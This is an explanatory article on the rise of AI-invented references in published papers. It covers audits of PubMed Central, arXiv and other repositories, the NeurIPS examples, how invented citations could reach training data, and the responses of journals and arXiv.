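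Springer Nature said it was investigating. Its research integrity director, Chris Graf, added that simple tools for finding invented references can also flag real ones. Aaron Tay (2026), head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes the article as retracted, but refers only to Retraction Watch's coverage. In March, Retraction Watch reported an investigation but no retraction.

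Atallah's account makes it likely that an AI tool produced the 12 references. But she did not say which tool it was, what she asked it to do, or whether it could search the web. Readers therefore cannot tell whether she requested recent papers or a set number of them, or how the references' dates compared with the tool's training cutoff. She may not have asked the tool for references at all. One reader of the Retraction Watch article described asking a language model to change the citation style of a bibliography and getting back nonexistent references that had not been in the original.

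### Two replacement lists

Atallah then sent Retraction Watch a revised draft with 21 references, but it could verify only four of them. After further questions, she sent a third list, with 25 references that all appeared to be real. She apologised for the confusion but did not explain it.

The reference lists in Atallah's second and third versions (2026) both give years, though neither is the published list. In the second version, 11 of the 21 references are dated 2020 or later. Four entries, dated 2001, 2009, 2013 and 2018, match records in the third version in every detail, so they are almost certainly the four that Retraction Watch verified. If so, Retraction Watch verified four of the ten earlier references and none of the 11 later ones. If the four real references were placed at random in the list, all of them would be among the ten earlier ones about one time in 28.

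Several of the other 17 are distorted references to real papers. For example, the second version lists a paper from 2000 on depression and medical treatment under *JAMA*, but it appeared in *Archives of Internal Medicine*. Walters and Wilder count a reference as real if its title and authors nearly match those of an actual paper. Based on a comparison with the third list, seven of the ten earlier references meet this standard, but only one or two of the 11 later ones do.

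Thin coverage of recent papers would produce this pattern. But this is a single short list, and Atallah has not said how she compiled it, so a language model may or may not have written those entries. The third list can't be used to identify what the 12 published references were meant to be, because it includes a review from the ninth issue of *Medicina* in 2025, which came out after the article was published in May.

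### Two audits of published papers

Two audits from May 2026 show that the case is extreme but that invented references are becoming more common. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

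Their program checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database assigns to each paper it lists. It compared each reference with the record for that number and, if the two didn't match, searched four databases for the cited work. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had the work. The program found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, but they did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

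The audit probably missed most invented references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit left out the 28.5 million references that had no identifier, which included websites and books but presumably also many invented papers.

The second audit supports this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They didn't try to classify each reference. Even before ChatGPT, a small and fairly steady share had no match, because some works are obscure and some titles are garbled. Zhao and colleagues treated this share as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models:

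estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were invented, as were 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends lasted until December, the four repositories gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central gained an estimated 8,140 in August alone, about twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found there in just over three years.

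Indexing lag could inflate the excess a little. Recent work cited in a 2021 paper has had years to enter the databases, while recent work cited in an August 2025 paper has not. But the lag can't explain a rise that began in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.44). The *Lancet* audit mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes as other possible contributors.

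Most affected papers have fewer fabricated references than Atallah's. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues likewise found many papers with a few invented references, and only a slight increase in papers where at least half the references had no match. Papers by one author or a small team had the highest rates of invented references.

### The years on invented references

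Both audits group their main results by the citing paper's publication date, not by the year given in the invented reference. They therefore show growth in invented references, but not that these references are concentrated in recent literature.

The *Lancet* audit describes one paper in which every invented reference was recent. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 60% of the 30 references checked in a 2025 article on urinary surgery were fabricated, and that all the fabricated ones were dated 2023 or 2024. But Topaz and colleagues picked this paper as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the other 2,809 papers.

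A list of invented references from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives more years. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers and printed 100 references from about 50 of them. Their company, GPTZero, sells the checker they used, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that the list also served to promote it. The first 55 entries carry these years:

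| Year on the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 6 |
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 13 |
| 2022 | 12 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 1 |

Most of the invented references are fairly recent, but their most common dates are three or four years before the conference, and only one is dated the year of the conference. Real references in machine learning are mostly recent too. GPTZero does not give the years of the real references in the same papers, so its data cannot show whether recent references were more likely to be invented. The counts are also skewed, because 13 of the 55 come from a single paper.

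Some entries are distorted references to real papers, and a few of those have the wrong year. RobotSlang, a 2020 paper on robots that follow spoken directions, seems to be listed as a 2024 paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Another entry may make the opposite error, dating a 2024 paper to 2023.

### From a reference list into training data

If a model invents a 2024 paper and an author cites it in a 2025 preprint, the reference may remain when a journal publishes the article. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the journal version. Google Scholar may then create an entry for the nonexistent paper, because it lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for nonexistent papers have multiplied since 2024.

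When a developer next collects training text, references to the invented paper may appear in the preprint, the journal version and perhaps a database entry. Most real papers have few citations after a year, so it would be hard to distinguish the invented paper from a real one of the same age by citation count alone. An invented paper dated 2005 would be easier to identify because a real one would have had two decades to collect citations.

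Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references in this way, but they did not test whether any model has learned one from a published paper and repeated it. The evidence covers only the earlier steps, from preprint to journal to search engine.

The effect is probably small for now. A model rarely learns a fact that it sees only a few times, and most invented references probably appear no more often than that. Xu and colleagues found that models seldom invent the same reference twice, so different authors would rarely spread the same one. By the estimates for August 2025, real references also outnumber invented ones by more than 250 to one in three of the four repositories. The ratio could be much lower among references to the newest papers, but the audits don't report those separately.

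Some invented references could become more common as authors copy them from one another. Zhao and colleagues' method would miss these, because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it.

Search tools could pass on an invented reference even if no model had memorised it. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve papers from an index before citing them. None was fabricated, though some had minor errors. But Tay warns that retrieval would no longer protect against fabricated references if databases such as Semantic Scholar indexed false records.

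One could test for re-entry by searching a public training collection for the references on the NeurIPS list, then asking models to complete them, some trained before the papers appeared and some after. If only the later models can, they probably learned the references from the papers.

### Retractions and arXiv's ban

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that the *Lancet* audit flagged, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would have journals retract only papers whose conclusions depend on one, and thinks many of the other cases are honest mistakes by authors who didn't check an AI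 tool's output. A correction would leave the paper in place but remove the false reference, and that removal is what matters for later readers and training data.

arXiv has chosen to penalise authors. According to Tay, it will ban them from submitting for one year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check text generated by a language model. Invented references count as such evidence, as do a chatbot's comments left in the text and placeholder data that the authors never replaced. After the year is over, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before its authors can post it on arXiv. Authors may still use AI tools, but they are responsible for whatever they submit.

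Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the terms in a thread on X and discussed them with *Nature*, but Tay notes that they were not on a formal arXiv page. arXiv can impose the ban only if someone notices the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, in the period they studied, 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators.
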